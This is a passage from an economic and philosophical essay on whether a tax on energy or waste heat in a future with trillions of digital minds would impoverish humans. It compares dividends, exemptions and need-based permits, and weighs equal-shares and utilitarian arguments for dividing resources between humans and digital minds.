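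*How to make a carbon tax reform progressive* (Klenert and Mattauch, 2015) shows how subsistence needs can produce this pattern. In its model, households differ only in how much they can earn, and each must buy a minimum amount of a polluting good, such as heating fuel, to survive. Suppose one household has 20,000 dollars, another has 100,000, and the minimum costs each of them 4,000. They have 16,000 and 96,000 left, so the richer household has 6 times as much as the poorer one to spend on other things. A 50% tax raises the cost of the minimum to 6,000 dollars, which leaves them with 14,000 and 94,000, and the richer household now has 6.7 times as much.

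If nobody needed a minimum amount of fuel, both households in the model would spend the same fraction of their income on it, and the tax would take the same share from each. Klenert and Mattauch prove that inequality still rises if the government uses the revenue to cut income tax rates, but falls if it pays everyone an equal amount. People without wages would gain nothing from a wage tax cut.

The model holds wages and pre-tax prices fixed, so it can't show how large the effect is in a real economy. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon, 2026) reviews 217 estimates covering 71 countries and reports a common finding that carbon taxes are more likely to be regressive in richer countries. The share of spending that goes on energy tends to rise with income among the very poor, who can afford little fuel, and then fall as people get richer. Dorband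 and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found that carbon taxes are more likely to be progressive where average income is below about 15,000 dollars a year.

Studies of the same country often disagree. For France, Linden and colleagues list four that found a carbon tax regressive and one that found it progressive. For the United States, they list three that found it regressive and one that found it took roughly the same share from everyone. The results depend partly on the data and methods and partly on what the tax covers. Taxes on heating fuel and electricity are more regressive than taxes on motor fuel. Taxing methane and nitrous oxide as well can make a carbon tax more regressive by raising food prices, though at least one study found the opposite.

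A tax on what human bodies need would fall heavily on food and heat, so it would probably be among the more regressive taxes. *Equity Implications of Net-Zero Emissions* (2024) compares several models of deep emissions cuts, and in all of them poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy in 2030, before any rebate.

### How far people can cut back

Households use less energy when it gets more expensive, but only a little less at first. A meta-analysis that Linden and colleagues cite found that a 10% price rise reduces energy use by about 2.2% in the short run. For electricity, estimates for six EU countries range from 0.6% in Luxembourg to 3.6% in Hungary. People may respond more strongly to taxes than to ordinary price changes. One study found that drivers in Sweden responded three times as strongly to the carbon tax. Over several years people can also insulate their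 homes or replace their boilers, which probably saves more, but Linden and colleagues note that researchers have studied these long-run responses much less.

Some of the reduction comes from people going without. Several studies find that poorer households cut back more than richer ones, and a household's heating bill may be lower only because its home is colder.

In Klenert and Mattauch's model, a household's energy use is

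*D* = *D*<sub>0</sub> + β(*I* − *PD*<sub>0</sub>)/*P*

Here *D*<sub>0</sub> is the minimum, *I* is the most the household could earn, *P* is the price including tax, and β is the fraction of the remaining money spent on extra energy. As the tax raises *P*, the second term shrinks. It reaches zero when the minimum costs everything the household could earn. At that point the household can't cut its use any further.

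For most people the minimum is well below 2 kilowatts. In *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated that a decent life could require as little as 15 gigajoules of delivered energy a year, or nearly 500 watts on average. At 500 watts, a human in the worked example would owe 219 dollars a year instead of 876. But the estimate assumes that everyone has very efficient housing, transport and appliances, which poor people can't get on their own.

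Even with perfect technology, a person could not get below the 120 watts that the body takes from food. If the tax covered that energy, a person would owe 53 dollars a year on it, sixty times what a 2-watt mind owes. Korinek and Stiglitz mention that technologists have imagined drugs that reduce how much energy people take in, and uploading people into a simulated world that needs less energy. People who chose uploading would no longer owe the tax on the body's energy, because they would no longer have a body.

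### How a fortune runs out

People can pay a tax out of wages while they have them. If wages fall below what people need to live, people have to pay the tax out of what they own. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes such a fall in wages as highly plausible in the long run.

Suppose a person has wealth *W*, which earns a return *r* after inflation, and pays living costs *c* and tax *T* each year. If *rW* is at least *c* + *T*, the wealth lasts for ever. Otherwise the person has to sell some of it each year, and it changes at the rate

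d*W*/d*t* = *rW* − (*c* + *T*)

Solving the equation shows that wealth which starts at *W* reaches zero after

−(1/*r*) ln(1 − *rW*/(*c* + *T*)) years.

Suppose a person has 400,000 dollars invested at a 4% return and spends 15,000 dollars a year on living costs (these numbers are also invented). The investments earn 16,000 dollars a year. Living costs and the 876-dollar tax come to 15,876 dollars, so the person can pay indefinitely, with 124 dollars a year to spare. If the government raises the rate fivefold, to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax is 4,380 dollars and the person needs 19,380 dollars a year. The money then runs out in about 44 years.

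| Years after the higher tax begins | Wealth left | Shortfall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $3,380 |
| 10 | $358,000 | $5,040 |
| 20 | $296,000 | $7,520 |
| 30 | $204,000 | $11,200 |
| 40 | $66,000 | $16,700 |

At first the person loses less than 1% of the fortune a year, and almost three-quarters of it is left after twenty years. Someone who was 60 when the tax began might never notice a serious problem, but someone who was 30 would be destitute at 74.

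This person could pay at most 1,000 dollars a year indefinitely, or 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so they could only just afford the 5-cent tax. At 10 cents the money would last 78 years, at 50 cents 28 years, and at a dollar 17 years.

Using less energy would make the money last longer. Nobody has tested whether the short-run response that Linden and colleagues cite holds for so large a price rise. If it did, and energy cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour before tax, the person would use about 24% less energy under the 25-cent tax, and the money would last 56 years instead of 44. If the person lived on 500 watts, the tax would fall to 1,095 dollars a year, the energy itself would cost about 1,300 dollars a year less, and the money would never run out.

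### Whose wealth the tax would use up

Only people within a certain range of wealth would run out of money because of the tax. With living costs of 15,000 dollars a year and a 4% return, anyone with less than 375,000 dollars would run out even without it. The 5-cent tax raises this threshold to 396,900 dollars, and the 25-cent tax raises it to 484,500. Someone with 100,000 dollars and no wage would last 7.8 years without the tax and 7.3 years with the 5-cent tax, so losing the wage harms them far more than the tax does.

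People above the threshold keep a fortune that lasts, but the tax still makes them poorer. At a return of 4%, paying 876 dollars a year for ever is equivalent to giving up 21,900 dollars today. The 25-cent tax is equivalent to giving up 109,500 dollars, more than a quarter of a 400,000-dollar fortune. Taking the equivalent of half that fortune would require a rate of about 46 cents. A tax could therefore take most of what many people own only if the rate were far above 5 cents or if people owned much less than in this example.

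### What rising wealth or cheaper living would change

Small changes in the rate of return make a large difference. At 5% instead of 4%, the 400,000 dollars would earn 20,000 a year, and the person could pay even the 25-cent tax forever. At 3%, the money would run out in 54 years even with no tax. Returns might well be high in an economy where machines do the work.

But an energy tax might also reduce returns. Some economists expect carbon taxes to lower the return on capital relative to wages. Linden and colleagues describe this effect as progressive because richer people own more capital. If digital minds did the work and humans lived on capital, the same effect would hurt humans. A fall in the return from 4% to 3.8% would make the 5-cent tax unaffordable, and the fortune would run out in 83 years.

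Lower living costs would also help. If machines made goods so cheaply that living costs fell from 15,000 dollars to 10,000, the person could pay the 25-cent tax and have 1,620 dollars left each year. But the goods that get cheaper may not be the ones that matter most. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that the technology for turning energy and silicon into more AI improves exponentially, whereas the biology that turns food and housing into people hardly changes. As AI bids up land and energy, a person might get free software and medical advice while paying more each year for heat and housing.

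The tax might also rise over time. If it grows at a rate *g* above inflation, the wealth needed to pay it for ever is

*c*/*r* + *T*/(*r* − *g*)

If the 876-dollar tax grew by 2% a year, the person would need 418,800 dollars, and the 400,000 would run out after about 88 years. If it grew by at least 4% a year, the rate the fortune earns, no amount of wealth would be enough. A tax on waste heat could rise this quickly in a fast-growing digital economy.

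People who own land or power stations would gain from the same scarcity, and their wealth might grow faster than the tax. Korinek and Stiglitz think many humans would still sell such assets. Humans might be less patient than AI systems, which could also earn more from the assets and so offer higher prices. Someone who sold a house early and put the money into bonds would miss the later rise in the house's value.

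### Efficient markets in which people starve

Klenert and Mattauch's model defines well-being only for people who have more than the minimum, so it does not cover those who can't afford that much. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) examines what happens to them. It drops the assumption, standard in theories of competitive markets, that everybody could survive without trading, for instance on food they grow themselves. Under that assumption, everybody also survives in a market economy, because people trade only when it benefits them.

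They describe a farming economy in which people differ only in how much land they own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has 100 people and 200 plots. Each plot produces one unit of food and takes one unit of labour to farm. Each person needs one unit of food to live and can supply four units of labour. The land could feed everyone twice over, but 40 people own five plots each and 60 own none.

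Farming all the land takes only 50 people. The 40 landowners work, which leaves ten jobs for the landless. The landless compete for these jobs until a full day's work earns one unit of food, the least a worker can survive on. Ten landless people live on that wage and the other 50 die. Each landowner eats 4.75 units.

Economists would call this outcome Pareto efficient, because no change could help one person without hurting another. The landowners and the ten labourers own all the food, so saving anyone else would mean taking food from them. No monopoly or pollution has distorted the market. Coles and Hammond prove that the usual theorems about the efficiency of competitive markets still hold when some people do not survive.

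If the government instead took half the rent from the land and shared it equally, all 100 people would live and each landowner would eat 3.5 units. That outcome is also efficient, so someone who prefers it has to appeal to something else, such as the value of 50 lives or a view about who should benefit from land. The model is static and treats death as immediate, whereas hunger usually kills slowly and often through disease. Coles and Hammond doubt that a more realistic model would change the main result.

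The economist Amartya Sen had already argued that famines could happen this way. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (Sen, 1981), he pointed out that they often occur without any significant fall in food supply per person. He explained this by looking at what people can legally obtain, and restated the explanation in *Food, Economics and Entitlements* (Sen, 1985). A person's entitlement is the set of all combinations of goods they could get by using, selling or trading what they own, including their labour. If none of these combinations contains enough food, the person starves. This can happen because someone loses land or the ability to work, or because wages fall or food prices rise.

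Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, according to Osmani, an economist who assessed Sen's theory. Sen called it a boom famine. War spending raised incomes in Calcutta, so its residents could pay more for food, and rural labourers, whose wages did not keep up, could no longer afford it. Bowbrick (1986), in *The causes of famine*, disputed this account and argued that Sen had underestimated Bengal's food shortage. That dispute concerns one province and does not affect Coles and Hammond's proof. Ravallion, in a survey of the economics of famines, concluded that the factors that turn a shock into mass starvation seem to be features of normal economies, not only of badly run ones.

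A boom driven by digital minds could harm humans in a similar way, because richer buyers would raise the price of land and energy. A resource tax would add to the harm by reducing what humans could buy with a given amount of wealth. Economists would still consider the tax efficient if it exactly equalled the damage done by each kilowatt-hour, even if some people could not pay it and stay alive.

An efficient outcome can also leave some people worse off. A person who loses a home to the tax is one of them, however much others gain. Sen wrote that famine deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance", and he stressed that by "entitlement" he meant what the law lets people obtain, without implying that the law is just.

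## Can rebates, exemptions or permits protect humans?

The usual way to stop an energy or carbon tax from hurting poor people is to return the revenue as an equal dividend. Anyone who uses less than average, as poor people usually do, then receives more than they pay. Equal dividends would protect humans if digital minds were few or each used as much power as a person does. But if there were a thousand frugal digital minds for every person, the dividend would give each human almost nothing. Permits that cover what each human needs would work much better, and they need not make the economy less efficient.

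### Equal dividends today

From 2019 to 2025 Canada's federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in most provinces and returned most of the money to households. The payment depended on province and family size, so burning less fuel did not reduce it. A family of four could receive up to 1,800 Canadian dollars in 2024–25, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024), and rural families received a little more.

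*A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024), by Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, estimates that by 2030–31, when the charge was due to reach 170 dollars a tonne, the average household in the poorest fifth would receive between 472 and 1,424 dollars a year more than it paid, depending on the province. Nearly every other income group would also gain on average, because firms pay part of the charge while households receive 93% of all the revenue.

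The charge also slows the economy a little, which lowers wages and investment income. When the PBO included these losses, the poorest fifth still gained between 410 and 1,275 dollars, but the richest fifth lost between 1,991 and 4,970. Rich households lose more partly because they have more investment income. If wages disappeared and everyone had to live on what they owned, losing investment income would matter to people at every level of wealth.

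Canada's consumer carbon charge ended on 1 April 2025. The government promised a last payment that month of up to 456 dollars for a family of four (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). Three months later it cut the lowest rate of income tax from 15% to 14%. Dahir and Shiell's *From Rebate to Rate Cut* (2025) compares household finances in 2026 with what they would have been under the old scheme. The poorest fifth are 289 to 934 dollars worse off, since the tax cut gives them less than 40 dollars on average, while the richest fifth are 1,979 to 4,057 dollars better off.

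Switzerland still runs such a scheme. It charges 120 francs for each tonne of carbon dioxide, spends a third of the revenue on climate measures such as better buildings, and returns the rest to firms and the public. According to the Federal Office for the Environment, the public's share is divided equally among all residents with compulsory health insurance, however much energy they use. In 2026 each person receives 61.80 francs from the country's environmental levies. A digital mind has no body to insure, so a dividend on Swiss terms would reach only humans, even though the law does not mention digital minds.

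### A dividend for every mind

In the worked example, with ten billion humans at 2 kilowatts each and ten trillion digital minds at 2 watts each, the tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour raises 17.5 trillion dollars a year. An equal rebate to all 10.01 trillion humans and digital minds would be 1.75 dollars each. A human who paid 876 dollars in tax would still be 874 dollars worse off. That money would go to the digital minds, which would each gain 87 cents after paying 88 cents in tax, for a total transfer of about 8.7 trillion dollars a year.

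With equal dividends, each party in effect pays tax only on the difference between its use and the average. In Canada the average is taken across Canadians, and a poor family usually uses less than that. In the example the average is 4 watts, far less than a human body needs to survive.

The result is very different if digital minds need 10 kilowatts each, as they might on present hardware. The same 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of digital power would support only two billion such minds. Each human and each digital mind would receive 1,460 dollars a year, so a human would gain 584 dollars and a digital mind would lose 2,920.

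If the government paid the dividend only to humans, each would receive 1,752 dollars and come out 876 dollars ahead. How well the dividend protects humans therefore depends on who is eligible for it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that cheap copying would make claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable", since every payment that helps digital minds survive also allows more of them to exist.

A dividend for every mind would also directly reward copying. A copy that runs at a thousandth of human speed uses about 2 milliwatts and owes less than a tenth of a cent in tax, but it would collect the full 1.75 dollars. If storing and registering such a copy cost 10 cents a year, owners would keep making copies until there were about 175 trillion recipients and the dividend had fallen to about 10 cents. A human would then get back about 10 cents of the 876 dollars paid in tax.

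### Equal permits

Equal tradable permits have the same effect. Suppose the government caps total energy use at 40 terawatts, which is what the two populations use in the example, and gives every human and every digital mind a permit for an equal share, 4 watts. A human who needs 2,000 watts has to buy permits for another 1,996, and each digital mind has about 2 watts to sell. If permits trade at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the human pays 874 dollars a year, the same amount a human loses under the tax with equal dividends.

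The table keeps digital power use at 20 terawatts and divides it among different numbers of minds.

| Digital minds | Power used by each | Equal share of 40 terawatts | Result for each human, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10 kW | 3,333 W | gains $584 |
| 10 billion | 2 kW | 2,000 W | breaks even |
| 100 billion | 200 W | 364 W | loses $717 |
| 1 trillion | 20 W | 40 W | loses $859 |
| 10 trillion | 2 W | 4 W | loses $874 |

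The digital economy uses the same amount of energy in every row. Humans lose because the same computing power supports more minds, each with a claim to an equal share. Most of the loss occurs by the time there are ten digital minds per human, and multiplying them another hundredfold adds only 157 dollars to it.

More copies that each need 2 watts would do further damage by raising the price of permits. Twenty trillion of them would need 40 terawatts. Adding the 20 terawatts that humans use would bring total demand to 60, which is 20 more than the cap allows. The permit price would rise until someone used less energy. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a human who still used 2 kilowatts would pay about 3,500 dollars a year.

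### Exempting basic needs

Another approach is to leave a basic amount untaxed. Since the early 2000s, many South African municipalities have supplied each household with 6,000 litres of free water a month, or 25 litres a day per person in a household of eight. Many poor households also receive 50 kilowatt-hours of free electricity a month. That averages 68 watts for the whole household, little more than half the power one human body gets from food.

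An allowance per household gives each person less in crowded homes. Residents of Phiri, a part of Soweto where several families often share a plot, sued the city of Johannesburg for 50 litres of free water per person per day. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 2009 and let the city keep its policy.

Some schemes give more help to people with greater needs. Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, offers customers with certain illnesses or medical devices roughly 500 extra kilowatt-hours a month at its lowest rate. A doctor or another qualified practitioner has to certify the need. In England, the WaterSure scheme caps the metered water bills of some families on state benefits who have at least three children or a medical condition that requires a lot of water. The cap is the average household bill in their area.

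Giving every mind the same flat allowance would be a serious mistake. Suppose the government exempts the first 500 watts, about the minimum for a decent human life, for each human and each digital mind. Digital minds that use 2 watts each would pay nothing. Each human who uses 2 kilowatts would owe 657 dollars on the 1,500 watts above the exemption, so humans would pay the entire tax.

Digital minds that used more than the exempt amount could avoid the tax by dividing themselves up. A firm that ran a one-megawatt machine as a single very fast mind would owe about 438,000 dollars a year, but it would owe nothing if it ran the same machine as 2,000 registered minds using 500 watts each.

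An allowance based on need removes this reward. If a digital mind needs 2 watts, each new copy brings an allowance of 2 watts, which leaves nothing to cover the maker's other machines. But the copy's own use is still untaxed, so the tax would not limit the number of copies that use only what they need. To limit total energy use, the government would also have to cap total allowances or charge whoever makes a copy.

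### Measuring need

A human's basic need is fairly easy to estimate. A birth certificate shows that a person exists, and age, climate and illness explain much of the variation in people's minimum needs. People could cheat by registering dead relatives or exaggerating an illness, but they cannot quickly copy a living body. A ceiling for ordinary cases, with extra energy for people with a medical certificate, would limit the losses from mistakes.

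Allowances are harder to set for digital minds because their owners can partly choose what the minds need. Slower minds need less power, so someone has to decide how fast a mind is entitled to run. A developer could also build a mind that needed 10 kilowatts to do what others did on 2 watts, then claim an allowance for all 10 kilowatts. The EU's carbon market deals with a similar problem by basing a factory's free permits on the emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants making the same product. A wasteful factory has to buy the rest of the permits it needs. Regulators could set a digital mind's allowance the same way, but they would first have to decide which minds were comparable.

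The energy people need also depends on their housing. A family in a draughty house uses more heat than one in a well-insulated house, and tenants cannot easily insulate their homes. An allowance based on the best-insulated houses would leave tenants paying tax on heat lost because their landlords had not insulated, while one based on actual use would remove the tax incentive to insulate.

A more general weakness of exemptions is that they lower the price of whatever they cover. If each person's first 2,000 watts are untaxed, someone who uses 1,500 saves no tax by using less, even though each untaxed kilowatt-hour does as much harm as a taxed one. That person might also use the spare 500 watts to run a home server for 250 digital minds and charge the minds' owner. The exemption would then be something like a tradable permit, but usable only at that address.

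### Who holds the right first

Somebody has to own a permit before anyone can trade it, and the harm from using energy cannot settle who that should be. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that economists had missed this by asking only how to restrain whoever causes a harm. He regarded harm as reciprocal. A London confectioner had used noisy machinery for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen wall. The noise harmed the doctor's practice, but stopping the machinery would harm the confectioner's business. The court had to decide which of them could harm the other, and it favoured the doctor.

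Another of Coase's cases is closer to the position of humans in a digital economy. Until 1876, a householder could light a fire in any room without trouble from smoke. That year his neighbours rebuilt their house with a much higher wall, and smoke began to fill his rooms. The Court of Appeal said he had caused the nuisance by lighting the fires. Coase thought both sides had caused it, because the rooms would not have filled with smoke unless there was both a wall and a fire.

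The waste heat from human homes would likewise become a serious problem only after digital minds had increased the world's energy use hundreds of times over. A heat tax on everyone would make humans start paying to use the atmosphere's capacity to shed heat. A law could instead give humans the right to keep producing as much heat as they do now and make digital minds pay for any additional heat. Coase's argument does not show which law is fairer, and digital minds could appeal to it just as well as humans could.

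Coase then showed that the starting rights need not affect how people use resources. In his example, a cattle-raiser's third steer would destroy 3 dollars' worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, he must pay the farmer 3 dollars to keep the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to give it up, so keeping it means forgoing that money. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than 3 dollars. The herd is the same size under both rules, but the rule affects how much money each man ends up with. This result holds only if bargaining costs nothing.

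### Permits for what humans already need

Billions of humans and trillions of digital minds could not bargain in pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that markets could in theory deal with externalities, but each effect of one party on another would need its own market, with one buyer and one seller. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) starts from this problem. If a government issues permits that anyone can trade, there can be one market with many buyers and sellers.

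In their 2011 review of the theory and evidence, *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call Montgomery's central result the independence property. Under certain conditions, a permit market meets its cap at the lowest total cost, and the same parties end up using the permits, no matter how the government first hands them out. A firm that receives free permits still has a reason to cut its emissions, because it can sell the permits it no longer needs.

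Suppose the government in the worked example issues permits for 2,000 watts to each human and 2 watts to each digital mind. The permits total the same 40 terawatts. A human who uses as much energy as before pays nothing. One who can manage on 500 watts can sell permits for the other 1,500 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and earn 657 dollars a year. Every kilowatt-hour a human uses therefore still costs 5 cents, because the human could have sold the permit for it.

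| Scheme | Cost or gain per human, per year | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, no dividend | loses $876 | 40 terawatts |
| Tax, equal dividend for every mind | loses $874 | 40 terawatts |
| Equal permits for every mind | loses $874 | 40 terawatts |
| Permits for existing needs | $0 | 40 terawatts |

Energy use is therefore the same whether humans lose hundreds of dollars a year or nothing, so a government can't justify the loss as necessary for efficiency. But the government forgoes 8.76 trillion dollars a year by giving humans their permits free. If it would have used that money to cut taxes that discourage useful activity, the free permits reduce efficiency, and someone who prefers the tax would have to show by how much.

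A tax could protect humans just as well if each person received a fixed credit of 876 dollars a year, regardless of their energy use. Denmark's deduction for cattle works similarly. But the credit would give less protection if the tax rate rose. At a dollar per kilowatt-hour, a person using 2 kilowatts would owe 17,520 dollars a year, and the credit would cover only a twentieth of that. A permit for 2 kilowatts would cover the same use at any price.

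### Evidence from existing permit markets

Evidence from real permit markets mostly fits the theory that the initial allocation of permits doesn't affect emissions. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2008) examines an air-pollution market in southern California, where regulators had randomly assigned plants to different cycles for receiving permits. The random assignment made it possible to separate the effect of the permits from other differences between plants. The results were consistent with the initial allocation having no effect on emissions, but they did not prove that it had none.

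Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, studied power producers in the EU's carbon market. Most of them stopped receiving free permits in 2013, but those in ten countries could still get some. He compared the two groups before and after the change and found that losing free permits did not change emissions overall. Firms bought more permits instead. He found some evidence that small emitters behaved differently, perhaps because trading was a burden for them.

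Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-an-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced these results and tested them with other methods. They generally agreed about the market as a whole and about large emitters, but mostly could not confirm the exception for small ones. They also found that changing the definition of which firms had lost their free permits reversed the direction of most estimated effects, so the evidence is less secure than the main result suggests. Hahn and Stavins found support for the independence property in some, but not all, of the programmes they reviewed.

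### When the starting allocation matters

The evidence comes from firms. A power station's owner will pay for a permit if it brings in more than it costs, however rich or poor the owner is. But what people can pay depends on how much they have, which economists call an income effect. Suppose a person has 10,000 dollars a year, needs at least 500 watts to stay alive, and faces a permit price of 3 dollars per kilowatt-hour. The permits would cost 13,140 dollars a year, so without a free allocation the person dies. If the person already owned those permits, they would not sell them for 13,140 dollars, or probably for any price.

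The final use of energy then depends on who received the permits, so the independence property fails for the people it would matter to most. Efficiency still does not require humans to lose, because both outcomes can be efficient, as they were in Coles and Hammond's farming economy.

Trading costs can also keep permits with their original holders. If finding a buyer and completing a sale costs more than the permit is worth, people will keep permits they hardly need while others go without. Households are far smaller than the small power producers Zaklan studied, so they might need an automatic service to trade for them. High trading costs are another reason to give permits to those who would otherwise have to buy them.

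Market power is another possible problem. A company that ran most digital minds and held most of the permits could leave some unused to push up the price of the rest. This wouldn't affect humans who held enough permits for their own needs, but others would have to pay the higher price. If humans held half of all permits and sold their spare ones through a single agency, the agency could also hold some back to raise the price for digital minds.

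A worldwide permit market makes sense for carbon dioxide but not for water, because the harm from using water depends on where people use it. Montgomery showed that if permits count units without regard to where the harm falls, the market may reach the cheapest outcome only from certain starting allocations. Water permits would therefore need a separate market for each source, and some might have too few traders to be competitive.

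### Rewarding heavy users

Governments often hand out permits according to past use, which rewards whoever used the most. If permits were worth 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American, who uses about 10 kilowatts, would receive 4,380 dollars' worth a year. Someone who had always lived on 500 watts would receive 219 dollars' worth. The rule would turn existing inequality in energy use into a property right, and frugal people would have reason to object.

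The objection is much weaker if permits are based on need. If every human received permits for 2,000 watts, with more for medical conditions and very cold places, the average American would have to buy permits for another 8,000 watts, at a cost of 3,504 dollars a year. The person who lived on 500 watts could sell permits for 1,500. This allocation would protect people's basic needs but not all luxury use, such as heating swimming pools, so some heavy users would lose money.

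Permits based on past use also encourage waste before the cut-off date. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd before bargaining so that the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. He thought this would change who got the money but not the final number of cattle. A firm that expected permits based on its energy use in a particular year could run millions of idle digital minds until that year ended. Governments can prevent this by using records from before they announced the scheme, if reliable ones exist.

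People could also lose their protection by selling it. Someone in debt might sell a permanent permit for cash and then have to buy energy at whatever price digital minds were willing to pay. If the government issued permits one year at a time and banned the sale of future years' permits, a person who sold one would lose no more than a year's protection.

Newcomers need permits as well. The law could require anyone who made a digital copy to cover its 2 watts with permits they already held, so that copying would not reduce anybody else's share. If the same rule applied to parents, it would cost them 876 dollars a year for each child, much like the levy Barry Walters proposed in Australia. A government could spare parents this cost by keeping a reserve of permits for children. If the human population kept growing at its current rate of a little under 1% a year, the reserve would have to supply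 about half a percent of the 40 terawatts in the first year, and slightly more in each later year.

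## Do those who need more owe more?

Free permits for existing needs would protect humans without wasting energy, so anyone who prefers the tax has to explain why humans should not get them. One explanation is that each human takes far more than an equal share of the world's resources and owes everyone else for the excess. On this argument, equality means equal energy use, but most egalitarians think that people who need more through no fault of their own have a claim to more. A utilitarian version is harder to answer, though it would justify taking everything humans have. If emulation were cheap, living in a body would be partly a choice, which would weaken some of the replies to these arguments.

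### The argument from equal shares

The argument has three steps.

- Each mind counts equally, whether it runs on neurons or chips.
- Minds that count equally have equal claims on resources that nobody made, such as sunlight or the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon.
- Anyone who takes more than an equal share owes the others for the rest.

Philosophers have defended versions of each step. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or came to exist in different ways. Peter Singer has argued for an egalitarian division of greenhouse gas emissions. In a chapter of *Having Too Much* (2023), Colin Hickey argues that people who use more than their fair share of the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases must cut back or share the benefits, even before any just institution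 requires it.

Among humans, whose bodies need similar amounts of energy, an equal share can be enough for everyone. But in the worked example, an equal share is 4 watts, enough to run two digital minds but only a thirtieth of the energy a human body takes from food. A person who used no energy except food would still exceed the share by 116 watts, so every human would be in debt for life.

Giving humans and digital minds equal consideration doesn't by itself entitle them to equal amounts of energy. Integrationists hold that each person's share of emissions should follow from a general theory of who ought to have what, so someone with greater needs might receive more. McLaughlin, in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, defends equal shares of emissions against this view, arguing that they can express who is historically responsible for climate change. That may be a good reason to charge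 countries that have burned coal for two centuries, but it offers little support for dividing energy equally between humans and recently created digital minds.

It is also uncertain which digital minds count at all. Several of Caviola and Saad's survey respondents were confident that only a being with experiences can have welfare. Others thought a system might have welfare without feeling anything, for instance because getting what one wants may be good in itself. Giving equal shares to systems that feel nothing would take energy from humans for nobody's benefit if those systems have no welfare, but excluding them would be unjust if they do.

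By the same argument, digital minds on present hardware would owe humans, because at 10 kilowatts each they would use more than an equal share. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it incoherent to extend moral standing to AI while ignoring the environmental impact of its computational "body".

The argument also leaves out who created the shortage. If 40 terawatts were divided among ten billion humans alone, each would get 4,000 watts, and someone using 2,000 would owe nothing. Creating ten trillion digital minds would put that person in debt without any change in their behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect that societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs. By the same reasoning, whoever makes a digital mind should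 provide for it out of resources they already hold, so the new mind would still have a claim, but mainly on its maker.

### Welfare per watt

Utilitarians judge an action by the total welfare it produces, so they have no basic commitment to equal shares. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice others make than those others lose. Digital minds could be super-beneficiaries just by needing few resources to run, but they could also qualify in other ways.

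- Designers could give them more pleasure. Hunger and boredom limit human enjoyment. Evolution may also have made pain stronger than pleasure, since an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal gains it nearly as much.
- Designers could give them wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. This would matter if welfare consists of getting what one wants.
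- Designers could choose their size. It would be a coincidence if minds as large as ours produced the most welfare from a given amount of resources.

With these possibilities, the utilitarian argument could hold even if digital minds needed more energy than people. Suppose a digital mind uses 10 kilowatts and has a hundred times the welfare of a human who uses 2.4 kilowatts. It then produces about 24 times as much welfare per watt. Running faster would not by itself raise welfare per watt, because a faster mind uses proportionally more electricity.

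Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to give every resource to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful, though they do not recommend this. Under a uniform tax, by contrast, a rich human could pay and carry on living. A utilitarian government would take resources from whoever gained least from them, so it would have to treat humans and digital minds differently and could not claim that its policy was neutral.

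Many moral theories reject the utilitarian conclusion. Under some, giving away one's own property is generous but not obligatory, and taking other people's is forbidden. Under others, we have duties only to beings who exist, so nobody would have to create super-beneficiaries. This second objection no longer holds once they exist, and its strictest form would also remove any duty to protect future generations from climate change.

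Humans might instead claim a right to favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other races. They add that a digital assistant or colleague could be socially closer to someone than a human stranger on another continent.

### What a secure human share would cost

Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise by comparing three ways to divide the world's resources. Humans could receive everything, super-beneficiaries could receive everything, or humans could receive 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. They estimate that the last division would be about 99.99% as good as the best outcome for a utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as good for an ordinary human as receiving everything. It would also hedge against being wrong about morality.

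The utilitarian figure is correct if welfare rises in proportion to resources. The human share depends on the size of the economy. The table shows what 0.01% would give each of ten billion people, counting only energy.

| Total energy available | Share of each human |
|---|---|
| 40 terawatts, as in the worked example | 0.4 W |
| 50,000 terawatts | 500 W |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 1,700 W |
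| The whole output of the Sun | about 3.8 trillion W |

In the worked example, the compromise would starve everyone. Providing 500 watts per person, about the minimum for a decent life, would take 12.5% of the energy there, which is 1,250 times the proposed share of 0.01%. For that share to supply 500 watts per person, the economy would have to use about 2,500 times as much energy as today's, and waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable long before that. Shulman and Bostrom assume astronomical wealth, so their proposal makes sense for a civilisation spread through space. It would not protect people during the transition, when a resource tax is more likely to matter.

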